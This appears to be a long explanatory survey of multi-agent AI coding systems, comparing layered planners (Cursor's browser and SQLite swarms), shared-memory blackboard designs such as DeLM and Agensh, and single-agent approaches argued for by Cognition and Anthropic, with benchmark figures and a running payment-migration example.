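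It dropped both and let workers commit code with small errors, expecting another agent to fix them soon. The browser swarm peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and made some 10 million tool calls in a week. According to Lin, the error rate stayed small and steady. Lin suggests that an agent could regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it on a separate branch for release.

Even with a steady error rate, the program may almost never build. If errors arise independently and three are awaiting repair on average, the chance that there are none at a given moment is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. A worker may also be unable to test its own change while another agent's error stops the code from compiling. Splitting the browser into many self-contained packages probably helped with this, and Lin reports that the run that did so spent far less time waiting for code to compile.

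Two days after Cursor announced the browser, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly either. The code was repairable within days. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed build instructions that Cursor had since added, and on 19 January the browser displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, with some badly drawn buttons. An engineer at Cursor told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he would not delete Chrome for it.

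*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how the critic then directed a single Codex agent to build a browser. In three days, the agent wrote 20,000 lines of code that could display basic web pages without any outside Rust libraries. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines. The comparison is loose, because the smaller browser had a narrower goal and a skilled person steered the work throughout. Still, it shows that the number of commits or lines of code is a poor measure of global progress.

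### Coordination failures and their remedies

By July Cursor had rebuilt the swarm. It wrote its own version control system because Git could not keep up with hundreds of agents. The new system handles peaks of about 1,000 commits per second. Most of the other changes address ways that agents can produce a bad combined result even when each one does reasonable work.

Lin calls the most damaging of these failures split-brain design. Two planners that don't know about each other implement the same concept differently in different parts of the code. In the payment example, one subplanner might have every service convert its amounts to cents, while another puts the conversion in a shared component. Each branch can pass its own tests, but a payment that goes through both conversions charges the customer a hundred times too much. Cursor responded by changing the planners' instructions. Planners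 must now make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and make sure that no two branches below them decide the same question.

That only works if a planner foresees which questions will come up. Planners can also knowingly disagree and repeatedly undo each other's changes to the same files. Cursor therefore has agents record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document, and the compiler checks these references. If two planners record contradictory decisions, an agent called a reconciler merges the documents, and the references carry the outcome to the dependent code. Decisions recorded this way reach the agents they affect directly, whereas a remark in a handoff report could be lost in one of several summaries.

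Merge conflicts, in which two agents have changed the same lines of code, also caused trouble. Lin wrote in January that workers could handle these themselves, but in July wrote that they are bad at it and tend to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. A neutral agent now resolves each conflict. This brings back part of the integrator's job, but only conflicting changes go through the neutral agent. Agents can also flag a file that has grown too large, and the system blocks further commits to it until another agent has split it up.

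Agents were also reluctant to change core code even when it was wrong, which Lin attributes to their experience with code that people were working on too. Cursor now lets an agent break core code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old version then fails to compile. Each agent that hits one of these errors finds the comment and updates its own part, so no planner needs to know which agents the change affects.

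Cursor also brought back independent checks. Some reviewers read a worker's whole transcript, others only its output or only the code, and some run on different models. The reasoning is that reviewers with different information make different mistakes. If three reviewers each independently miss half of all errors, only one error in eight gets past all of them. Reviewers using the same model and transcript would probably miss many of the same errors. Lin suspects that these reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the later runs, but did not test the system without them.

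The last addition is the Field Guide, a folder that belongs to the agents. The system gives every agent its index page at the start, and the agents decide what goes in it, within a line limit. Since a model does not learn from one run to the next, the most useful entries are things that surprised an agent and would surprise the next one too. An entry on the payment library's use of cents, for example, would reach every new worker in every branch, but so would a mistaken entry. Lin calls the guide an early experiment with promising results.

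### Rebuilding SQLite

To test these changes, Cursor gave the old and new swarms a task that the old one had struggled with. They had to implement all 835 pages of SQLite's manual in Rust, without access to SQLite's source code, its tests, the finished program or the internet. Cursor graded them with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known correct answers, and never told the agents about it. Afterwards, staff checked the code and the runs for cheating and shortcuts.

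Both swarms ran with four model setups. Two used the same model for planner and workers, and two paired an expensive planner with workers running Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheaper model. Lin's report gives the highest and lowest costs, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the others, taken from Cursor's chart.

| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
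| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

After four hours, the new swarm had passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on the mix of models, and the old swarm between 11% and 77%. The new swarm did better with every mix, and all four of its runs eventually passed the whole suite. The old swarm also reached 100% with Fable 5 as planner, and 97% with Opus 4.8. With those models, the two swarms differed more in how they reached their final scores than in the scores themselves.

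With Grok 4.5, the new swarm reached 80% in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old swarm within two hours.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 by the pause | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages | 54 | 9 |

Commit counts were a misleading measure of progress. The old swarm made about 70 times as many commits as the new one, but its agents were mostly colliding, and 1,173 of them had worked on the most contested file. Its 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the database's query language, which is what split-brain design would produce. The new swarm settled on nine packages early and never added another.

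Most of the fall in conflicts may reflect the fall in commits. The old swarm had about one conflict per commit. If the new one kept up its early pace, it made around 2,000 commits in four hours, and its just under 1,000 conflicts work out to about one for every two commits. If so, the biggest improvement was that planners generated less unnecessary work, and better handling of collisions came second.

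The old swarm also wrote far more code to reach similar scores. With Fable 5 as planner, it wrote 64,305 lines for the database engine, while the new swarm wrote 9,908. With Opus 4.8, the counts were 19,013 and 4,645. These counts must leave out a lot of code, because *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) reports about 200,000 lines of Rust in the one codebase that Cursor published, which came from a further run with Opus 4.8. They are more useful for comparing the two swarms than for judging the size of a complete database.

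Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and over 90% in most, so a cheap worker model saves a lot. The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373 and their planners about $1,190, whereas the Composer workers under Opus 4.8 cost $411 and their planners about $930. By The Decoder's figures, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus run 2.6 billion, so the average token was only about 1.4 times as expensive in the GPT-5.5 run. Most of the difference in total cost therefore came from the number of tokens, although The Decoder attributes the gap between the workers almost entirely to price. The Fable 5 planner cost slightly less than the Opus planner because it wrote much less, but its workers used several times as many tokens. Studies that vary the planner's strength can test whether these patterns hold more generally.

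### Limits of the SQLite result

The old swarm already had layers, so the experiment is much better evidence for the July remedies than for layered planning itself. It also can't show which remedy mattered, because Cursor introduced them together. Lin reports one run for each mix under each design, on a task chosen because the old swarm had done badly at it. Cursor had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but left it out after the model fell into runaway spirals that Cursor had no time to fix. If it had been included, the claim that the new swarm works with every mix might not have held.

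No run shows what a single agent would have achieved. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", for $5,153 and $20,057 respectively, but graded the results only informally. These runs were probably swarms with one model in both roles, since Lin describes the Opus code as the swarm's output. A fair comparison would give one agent the same manual and budget, let it compact its context as often as needed, and grade it on the same suite.

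SQLite is also an unusually favourable test case. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* points out that the manual is complete and stable, that the Rust compiler catches many mistakes immediately, and that sqllogictest can check the answers without human judgement. In most software projects, people are still working out what they want. The models had also very probably seen SQLite's public source code in training. That would have helped both swarms alike, so it does not explain the gap between them, but it makes the 100% scores less impressive.

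A perfect score on the suite does not mean that the swarm had implemented the whole manual. Sqllogictest checks the answers to queries, but not recovery after a crash, heavy simultaneous use or the database's interface for C programs. The published codebase has no C interface and no protection against two programs writing to the same file at once, so a planner that relied on this suite to decide when to stop would have stopped too early.

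Cursor had a commercial interest in the result. Two of the three cheapest mixes relied on its own model, and the third relied on a Grok model from SpaceX, which had recently bought Cursor for $60 billion. In September Cursor began selling a similar design called Projects, in which a coordinator that writes no code directs other agents and all of them share a set of files. Lindh, in *Introducing Projects*, says that people who mainly use it merge six times as many code changes, while new users merge 30% more. The heaviest users are likely to be people whose work suits the tool, so the larger figure probably overstates its effect. The SQLite scores may be right, but so far only Cursor has reported them, and an outside group would have to repeat the experiment to confirm them.

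### Smaller contexts or parallel work

Lin suspects that swarms work well more because of their smaller contexts than because of parallel work. If so, layered planning should help even when speed doesn't matter and on tasks of moderate size. Two runs could test this. The first would use Cursor's swarm with one worker at a time, keeping the same subtasks and fresh contexts. The second would give the same subtasks to one agent that keeps a continuous history. If Lin is right, the first run should match the full swarm for the same number of tokens, though it would take longer, and the second should do clearly worse.

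*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) reports an experiment much like the second run. A single agent received the same instructions as the workers in a multi-agent system but carried them out in one shared context. The multi-agent system's advantage came from its separate contexts, not from the division into subtasks. This supports Lin, though the tests included simulated chores and online shopping, which are much shorter tasks than building a database.

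Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord that points the other way. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Since the four worked at the same time, they could finish in about half the time. In Ord's model, $n$ agents that use $t$ tokens each do as well as one agent that uses

$$n^{\lambda}\, t$$

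tokens, where $\lambda$ measures how little they get in each other's way. At $\lambda = 1$ nothing is lost. Ord's estimates imply that ten agents do the work of only three to five, which puts $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If smaller contexts were the main benefit, one would expect a swarm to need fewer tokens than a single agent, or at least no more. It remains possible that smaller contexts do help and that coordination uses up more than they save.

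The most direct evidence on coding comes from *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), which had agents build whole code repositories. In long runs, the multi-agent systems were ahead of a single agent at equal time, but at equal cost they overtook it only late in the run. In a test on Codex only, clearing the single agent's context gave it a faster start and, on one task, closed most of the gap without any parallel work. On Claude Code, without context clearing, the multi-agent system led after two hours in every comparison, but the single agent had roughly caught up by the end, scoring 66.5 against the multi-agent system's 70.5 on one task and 71.4 against 69.6 on another. Multi-agent runs also lost more passing tests when an edit broke code that other parts depended on, so they could lose their lead on a project whose parts were hard to separate.

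## Shared memory with no planner in charge

In a layered system, a worker's discovery passes up through one set of planners and down through another. The alternative is a common store that every worker reads and writes. If one worker finds out that the new payment library counts in cents, it writes this down once, and the others can read it immediately. Workers also use the store to choose their own subtasks, since it shows which are finished, which another worker has started and which remain.

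In the earlier example with 1,000 workers, each handoff preserves a detail 90% of the time. A detail that crosses from one branch to another passes through three reports and three sets of instructions, so it survives 53% of the time. With a common store, it only has to survive one handoff, the writing of an entry, so the store does better if the second worker notices the entry more than 59% of the time.

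Each worker can also read the user's original request, so a planner doesn't have to repeat the rule that no public interface may change. In its April 2026 guide to coordination patterns, Anthropic points out that if one agent stops, the others go on reading and writing, whereas a planner's failure halts everything. The guide also describes a research project in which one agent reads academic papers and another reads industry reports. If the first identifies an important researcher, the second can look into that researcher's company without waiting for a planner to see the connection.

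### Hearsay-II and its scheduler

Computer scientists call such a store a blackboard, after a design from early speech recognition. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) described a program that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. The program had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly.

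Speech is ambiguous at every level. If a listener can't tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", one short phrase can have four readings. Hearsay-II recorded possible interpretations on the blackboard as hypotheses, each with a credibility rating, at levels from sound segments to syllables, words and phrases. Independent programs called knowledge sources added and changed the hypotheses. Each knowledge source had an action and a condition that described when it could contribute. For example, one turned sound segments into syllables, and each new syllable triggered another, which looked up the words containing it. Knowledge sources didn't call one another, and no central program fixed the order of the steps.

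The trouble was that far too many actions became possible at once. The word program typically proposed about 50 words for each syllable position, so five positions in a row would allow over 300 million combinations. Hearsay-II therefore had a scheduler, which estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the best one:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in Q_t} v(a, B_t).$$

Here $Q_t$ is the queue of waiting actions, $B_t$ is the content of the blackboard and $v$ is the estimated usefulness. Another knowledge source, STOP, ended the run when it found a complete sentence with a high enough rating or when the system had used up its resources. Hearsay-II had separate components that decided what ran next and when to stop, but no planner that wrote a plan and handed out subtasks.

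### Blackboards made of language models

Early LLM versions also kept some central control. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a system whose agents had roles such as critic, conflict-resolver and cleaner, and communicated only through the blackboard. A control unit, itself a language model, read the blackboard and picked which agents would act in each round. When Han and Zhang removed the control unit and let every agent decide whether to respond, accuracy on three sets of exam-style questions changed by at most about half a point. But the agents used 2.9 to 4.5 times as many tokens, apparently because too many of them chose to respond. The questions were short, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on a task that agents have to divide among themselves.

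*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the main agent plans the solution but does not assign work. The system answers questions from large collections of data files, one of which has 1,556 files. Each helper agent studies one group of files in advance. The main agent posts requests for the data it needs, and each helper decides whether it can help. For comparison, Salemi and colleagues ran the same agents with a main agent that assigned tasks to helpers by name. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average score on three benchmarks was 28.5% when helpers volunteered and 24.0% when the main agent assigned the work. With Claude 4 Opus, the scores were 31.4% and 27.6%.

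A planner can assign subtasks well only if it knows what each worker knows, and this planner had not seen the files. In one case, the version in which the planner assigned subtasks used a general measure of protein abundance from the wrong spreadsheet and answered 74, while the version in which workers volunteered found the right spreadsheet and the correct answer, 60. However, broadcasting every request cost 1.8 times as much, and part of the gain may come from consulting more workers. Having the planner call every worker each time would test this.

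### How agents claim their own work

Newer systems remove the planner altogether. If $B_t$ is now the common store, agent $i$ picks its next subtask by

$$u^i_t = \pi(g, B_t),$$

so the function $\pi$, which used to belong to the planner, runs inside every worker.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a system with shared memory and no planner in charge. The shared memory holds a queue of subtasks and a log of findings. The first agent to start reserves part of the work and lists other parts for its peers, but after that it has no special role. Any agent can add a subtask or claim an open one. The first claim wins, and no agent may hold more than one unfinished claim. Every agent can see who owns each subtask and whether that owner is still running.

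Agents can add entries to the log but can't change old ones. A FACT entry records a finding and its evidence, and a FAIL entry records an approach that didn't work and the conditions under which it failed. Agents can attach files, which others inspect or copy only if they need them. In the payment example, worker A could post that the new library counts in cents and attach its converter, and worker C could post a FAIL entry for its refund workaround. The planner with a ledger lost both findings when it reset its workers.

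Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents use a computer's command line. They compared it with two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, each tested both alone and as a planner that creates its own workers.

| System | Tasks solved | Minutes | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | | | |
| Codex alone | 71.7% | 26.9 | $9.01 |
| Codex with workers | 71.7% | 20.0 | $25.80 |
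| DeLM, two agents | 85.0% | 17.5 | $13.65 |
| DeLM, four agents | 81.7% | 13.2 | $23.90 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | | | |
| Claude Code alone | 81.7% | 130.8 | $20.31 |
| Claude Code with workers | 80.0% | 138.6 | $30.88 |
| DeLM, two agents | 93.3% | 64.8 | $17.91 |
| DeLM, four agents | 89.2% | 52.5 | $29.98 |

This is the best measured case for doing without a planner, because each comparison used the same models and DeLM was both faster and more accurate. Much of the extra speed came from less waiting. On one task, the planner in Claude Code spent 73% of its time waiting for its workers, while four DeLM agents spent 2% of theirs waiting for each other.

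The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the test had only ten tasks and the 85% figure has a standard deviation of 13 points over three runs. When Mao and colleagues removed parts of DeLM one at a time, each removal slowed two agents to roughly the speed of one but lowered accuracy by no more than 3.3 points. The lead of 12 to 13 points over a single agent therefore doesn't depend on any one of these parts.

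In a second set of ten tasks, from the software benchmark DeepSWE, Claude Code scored 71.7% alone and 50% with workers, while DeLM scored 88% to 91%. Most of the failed runs with workers produced an empty answer or ran out of time. Often the planner held back its final change while waiting for workers that the program then cut off after ten idle minutes. Better rules for waiting might have helped the planner avoid many of these failures.

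In three of the four comparisons on these benchmarks, four DeLM agents were less accurate than two. Each agent submits its own complete solution, and with four agents, more of each solution comes from other agents. A shared store protects the system when an agent stops, but it also means that one agent's faulty component can end up in several solutions.

### From one agent to 1,024

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested such a design with up to 1,024 agents. The agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had six hours to rebuild a program from scratch, with a compiled copy to run but no source code or internet access. Their prompts were identical except for each agent's number. Each agent explored the program, announced which piece of work it was claiming, wrote and checked the code, merged it and then chose another piece. On the benchmark's five hardest tasks, the average share of hidden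 tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On pandoc, a document converter, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

The agents also organised themselves to some extent. In the pandoc run with 1,024 agents, several took on merging other agents' code. An agent with code to merge would contact a few of these integrators, hand its work to the first that responded and cancel the other requests. Having several integrators avoids the queue that formed behind Cursor's single integrator.

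But the returns diminish quickly. Zhan and colleagues started the agents gradually, which works out to about 4,800 agent-hours for the largest swarm and about 700 for the swarm of 128. Seven times as much work raised the pandoc score by four points. They also didn't test a version with a planner, so the results show that a swarm can grow without one, but not that it does better than a swarm with one.

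Ordinary software also did part of a planner's job. It started the agents one at a time to reduce clashes, told any agent idle for ten minutes to look for more work, and reminded all of them 45 minutes before the end to stop adding features and merge what they had.

Agents also have more to read as the swarm grows. In DeLM with GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, reading the store accounted for 9% of the total cost with two agents and 18% with four. Agensh limits most entries to 100 characters, or roughly 25 tokens, but if each of 1,024 agents posts one entry, every agent has about 25,000 more tokens to read. The system shows an agent at most the latest 2,000 entries, which is about two per agent in a swarm of that size. An agent can find older entries by keyword search, but only if it has some reason to look for them.

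*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), which compared eight ways of coordinating agents, suggests that the choice also depends on the model. It reports that groups of agents that organised themselves outperformed hierarchies designed in advance by 14%, but that the fixed structure did better with weaker models.

### Duplicate work and reactive loops

Agents that apply the same $\pi$ to the same goal and the same store tend to choose the same subtask. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures,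 even though they could talk to each other.

If three workers each pick one of 12 payment services at random, at least two will pick the same one 24% of the time. If each instead has a 60% chance of picking invoices first, as the 18 agents out of 30 might suggest, at least two will start with invoices 65% of the time.

Exclusive claims prevent most clashes of this kind. When Mao and colleagues hid who owned each subtask and the status of other agents, two agents were slower than one, because they discovered that their work overlapped only after both had spent time on it. When claims were visible, an agent tuning an optical device noticed that another had just claimed the same five settings, so it stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design.

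A claim only covers the work it describes, though. If one worker is moving the invoices service and another the subscriptions service, they have separate claims, but both may write incompatible converters for cents. Cursor relies on its planners to prevent this. Without a planner, no agent has that job, just as no agent was responsible for the hard parts of the browser when Cursor's agents shared a task file.

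Anthropic's April guide describes duplicate work as a problem with known engineering solutions, such as locks, version control and dividing up the store. It describes reactive loops as a harder problem. In a reactive loop, agent A writes a finding, agent B writes a follow-up, and A responds to that. In the payment example, A might post its converter, B might suggest moving it into a shared component, and A might revise it and ask B to check the result. Every entry is a reasonable response to the last one, and no text repeats, so neither agent has a reason to treat the exchange as a loop. Meanwhile, no other service moves to the new library.

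The guide recommends deciding in advance how the work will end. The system can stop after a fixed time, after a set number of cycles without new findings, or when a designated agent decides that the store contains a good enough answer. The second rule may miss a reactive loop, since each response can look like a new finding. A designated agent could catch the loop, but then one agent again judges the progress of the whole system, much as STOP did in Hearsay-II.

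The guide advises starting with a planner and workers for most uses, and changing the design where it causes trouble. It also describes a common hybrid, in which a planner runs the overall task and agents use a shared store for one subtask that needs close collaboration. By the guide's reasoning, the payment migration should use a coordinator that gives each worker its own service, because the services are separate. That is sensible until one worker discovers something that affects all the workers, such as the missing partial refunds.

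### Swarms that search code and build games

The August report from Anthropic describes two larger tests of agents that shared a forum. In the first, 45 agents with identical prompts looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the agents sharing a forum found 266 flaws, while the independent agents found 21.

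The raw totals of flaws found are misleading. The swarm used about four times as many tokens as the independent agents (27 million versus 6.5 million). The independent agents were also told to search the core code, while roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it. Counting only flaws in the core code, the swarm found about 4.9 per million tokens and the independent agents 3.2, a difference small enough that Anthropic called the two methods comparable.

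The swarm and the independent agents also found different flaws. Only 12 flaws appeared in both lists, and the independent agents found nine that the swarm missed despite its larger budget. The swarm's agents searched where flaws seemed easiest to find, built tools, and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Assigned searches cover places that no agent would choose. Since the swarm differed both in having a forum and in choosing its own targets, the experiment can't show how much the forum contributed.

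An agent that misses a flaw doesn't harm the others' work, but building software is harder to share because the parts depend on each other. In the second test, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository. One prompt only told them to form teams. A second named the teams to form, such as programmers, artists and play testers. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

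The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. They were hard to learn, had confusing interfaces and ran at the wrong speed for people. This is only weak evidence that a planner doesn't matter, because when every game fails, the comparison can't reveal a modest advantage for any of the three arrangements. Appointing a chief in a prompt also changes less than building a layered system like Cursor's.

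The choice of model mattered much more. Anthropic counted how many pull requests, or proposed changes to the shared code, the agents merged. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980. Both left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up on them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents worked on the same files as each other. The timid habits that Cursor saw in its first design may therefore have come partly from the models of the time. But merging most of its changes did not make Sonnet 5's games better, so the share of merged changes is another poor measure of global progress.

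### Facts that only one agent holds

Agents can pass on a finding through shared memory only if one of them writes it down and the others take it seriously. Anthropic tested this with a hidden-profile task, which psychologists use to study groups of people. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have been enough to show which option was right.

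Across 400 rounds per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups running the other models. Four voters choosing at random would produce a majority for the better option 31% of the time, counting ties as failures, so most of the other models' discussions helped little or did harm. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence but had trouble bringing it together.

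The payment workers could fail in the same way. Suppose all three have found that a full refund followed by a new charge passes the tests, but only C has found that it changes the public interface. If A and B post that the workaround is fine, C may not mention its objection, or may drop it once the others agree. A planner would not necessarily do better, since it would receive C's finding only if C included it in a handoff report. But the planner could collect each worker's findings separately, before any worker had seen the others' conclusions.

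Telling agents to pay more attention to a lone objection would make them easier to mislead. In a related experiment, Anthropic had an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which gave false information at a set rate. At higher rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The reports overlapped, so an agent could in principle identify the unreliable scout by looking for contradictions. DeLM allows a more direct check by requiring each FACT entry to include its evidence. A worker that doubts C's objection can run the refund itself and see whether the interface changes.

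## One agent that keeps the whole history

A fact can't get stuck with the wrong agent if there is only one agent. In this design a single agent both plans and works, and it chooses every action from everything it has seen so far:

$$u_t = \pi(g, H_t).$$

In the payment example, the agent that moved invoices also moves the subscriptions service, so its context still contains the converter, the failed tests and its own reasoning. However, the agent can only do one thing at a time, and $H_t$ keeps growing.

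The best-known argument for this design is "Don't Build Multi-Agents", a June 2025 essay by Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Yan has since softened his advice, while Anthropic, which uses workers in many of its own agents, has moved somewhat closer to it.

### Decisions that nobody states

*Context Engineering* (2025), a commentary on the essay, quotes its two principles. One is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages". The other is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

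In the interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), Yan illustrated the problem with a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. A planner asks one worker for a background with green pipes and another for the bird. The first builds something that looks like a Mario game, and the second draws a bird from another game. Both followed their instructions, but the instructions didn't specify a style, so each worker had to pick one without seeing the other's choice.

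The same mistake could happen in many places in the payment services. Suppose the old library accepted fractions of a cent and the new one takes only whole cents. Worker A rounds to the nearest cent in the invoices service, while worker B rounds down in the subscriptions service. Both test suites pass. A's handoff report mentions a converter but not the rounding, which A hardly treated as a choice. Nobody notices the conflict until a customer's invoice and the matching charge differ by a cent.

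A summary also tends to record what an agent did but not why. A's code converts amounts to cents for the new library, then converts them back before responding, because no public interface may change. A worker that has read only "added a converter" could easily assume the second conversion is unnecessary and delete it.

Copies of the same model often make the same choice, as when 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents gave a code branch the same name. But a large task contains many such choices, and workers can still disagree on some of them. Suppose two workers face ten choices with two options each, and the model picks the more usual option 90% of the time. The workers agree on any one choice with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and on all ten with probability $0.82^{10}$, or about 14%.

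Giving every worker the planner's full history would tell it the reasons behind earlier decisions. Workers that run at the same time still could not learn each other's decisions from that history, because those decisions have not been made when the workers start. Yan therefore prefers agents that work one after another, each with the full record of those before it, which leaves little reason to have more than one agent.

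A planner could instead settle the shared choices in advance, as Cursor now requires, but it can only settle those it foresees. Yan also doubted in 2025 that workers could settle the rest by talking to each other. A good engineer keeps track of what a colleague knows, and Yan thought models could not yet do this well. Anthropic's hidden-profile experiments suggest that most models still could not a year later, though Mythos 5 was much better at it.

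### Reading divides more easily than writing

Yan made an exception for workers that only read. jxnl.co reports that Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding agent, restricted their workers to jobs such as listing files or looking for imports. Such a worker makes few decisions that another worker has to match. Research is mostly reading, while coding ends in writing, and LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* uses this difference to reconcile Yan's essay with an Anthropic post, published the same week, that described a successful multi-agent research system.

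Two workers reading in parallel can still return findings that contradict each other. The main agent then has to decide between them without having seen what either worker read.

In some code editors, a strong model described a change in ordinary language, and a smaller, faster model made the edit. When the description left out a detail, the edit went wrong, and Yan attributes many users' complaints about bad edits to such omissions. If an instruction for one edit can leave out something important, an instruction to move a whole payment service probably will too.

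### What Cognition changed in 2026

Cognition (2026) announced on 22 April that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. It said that a narrower class of multi-agent system works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents may advise on the code but only one changes it.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises the follow-up essay. Its most surprising example is a reviewer with no prior knowledge of the work. One Devin writes a change, and a separate agent, Devin Review, starts with only the changed lines and reads any other code it needs. It finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors and security holes.

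Withholding the history from the reviewer conflicts with the principle of sharing full traces. Cognition explains it by context rot, which affects a coding agent after hours of work but not a reviewer that has just started. The reviewer also has to work out what the change does from the code alone, so it may question something the coder took for granted, including an insecure method that the user asked for. The figures cover only reviewers without the history, so they are good evidence for having a reviewer but weaker evidence for withholding the history from it. They also don't show how many of the reviewer's complaints were wrong.

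The coding agent still needs the full history after the review, so that it can drop findings that conflict with the user's instructions or go beyond the task. For example, a reviewer of the invoices service might recommend that its responses give amounts in cents because the new library does. The coding agent can reject this because its history includes the rule that no public interface may change. Without this filtering, the two agents might get stuck in a loop or override the user.

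Cognition also lets an agent consult a different model when it gets stuck. Sharing context works better than isolation in this case, so Cognition gives the second model a copy of the agent's entire context. It also encourages the agent to ask a broad question, such as what to do next. A narrow question limits the answer to what the agent has already thought of, and the agent may be stuck because it overlooked a file.

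Cognition now uses a planner and workers for work that would take a week or span ten separate code changes. A manager Devin divides the task among child Devins, which run in parallel on separate virtual machines, and then combines their results. This seems to conflict with the rule of single-threaded writes, since several children write code at once. The rule probably holds within each child's piece, but the manager then has to divide the work so that the pieces don't depend on the same unstated decisions, which Yan had warned was difficult. According to ZenML, Cognition still considers it an open problem how a child can report a discovery that should change what the other children do, such as the one about cents.

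Cognition now accepts some multi-agent systems, but it still regards swarms whose agents negotiate freely with each other as "mostly a distraction". It has had a commercial interest in both positions, since it first sold a single agent and later a reviewer and a manager. The points on which it now contradicts its earlier essay are more credible than the bug counts.

### Anthropic's advice to fold workers back in

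Diane Sarkis's *Building agents* (Anthropic, 22 October 2026) advises companies to consider moving the jobs of planners and specialised workers back into one main agent. Sarkis describes a common pattern in which each team builds an agent for its own product and a central team then adds a planner on top, so the system's structure matches the company's organisation chart.

According to Anthropic, such companies can end up with hundreds of overlapping workers with no clear owner. Every team adds a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads first, until the rules contradict each other. Teams also write tests for their own subtasks, but no one maintains the full set, so managers base decisions on scores that are a poor measure of how well the whole system works.

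Instead of a planner with workers, a system can use one agent with a clear system prompt that loads specialised instructions when it needs them. In comparisons across several companies' systems, this design often beat both a planner with workers and a single agent with all its instructions in one long prompt. It was also often cheaper and faster per task. One company found that a single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. Another found that using about a dozen specialised workers made its customer-facing agent slow and its tone hard to keep consistent.

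These results are useful because they come from real deployments, but they are hard to weigh. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) notes that the customers are unnamed. "Frequently" could mean six comparisons in ten or nine in ten. Moving everything into one agent is also a chance to remove contradictory rules and duplicated tools, and the same cleanup might have improved a multi-agent system too. The results are therefore better evidence against dividing an agent by department than against dividing it at all. Anthropic has commercial reasons to favor either design, since a single agent uses fewer of the tokens the company sells but relies more on features of its platform.

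Anthropic had given a similar warning in its guide to building multi-agent systems. Some teams spent months on elaborate designs, then found that better prompting of a single agent worked equally well. In one experiment, Anthropic assigned planning, implementation, testing and review to separate agents, which used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. It concluded that developers should divide a project by the context each agent needs. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons behind the code.

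### How one agent gets through long work

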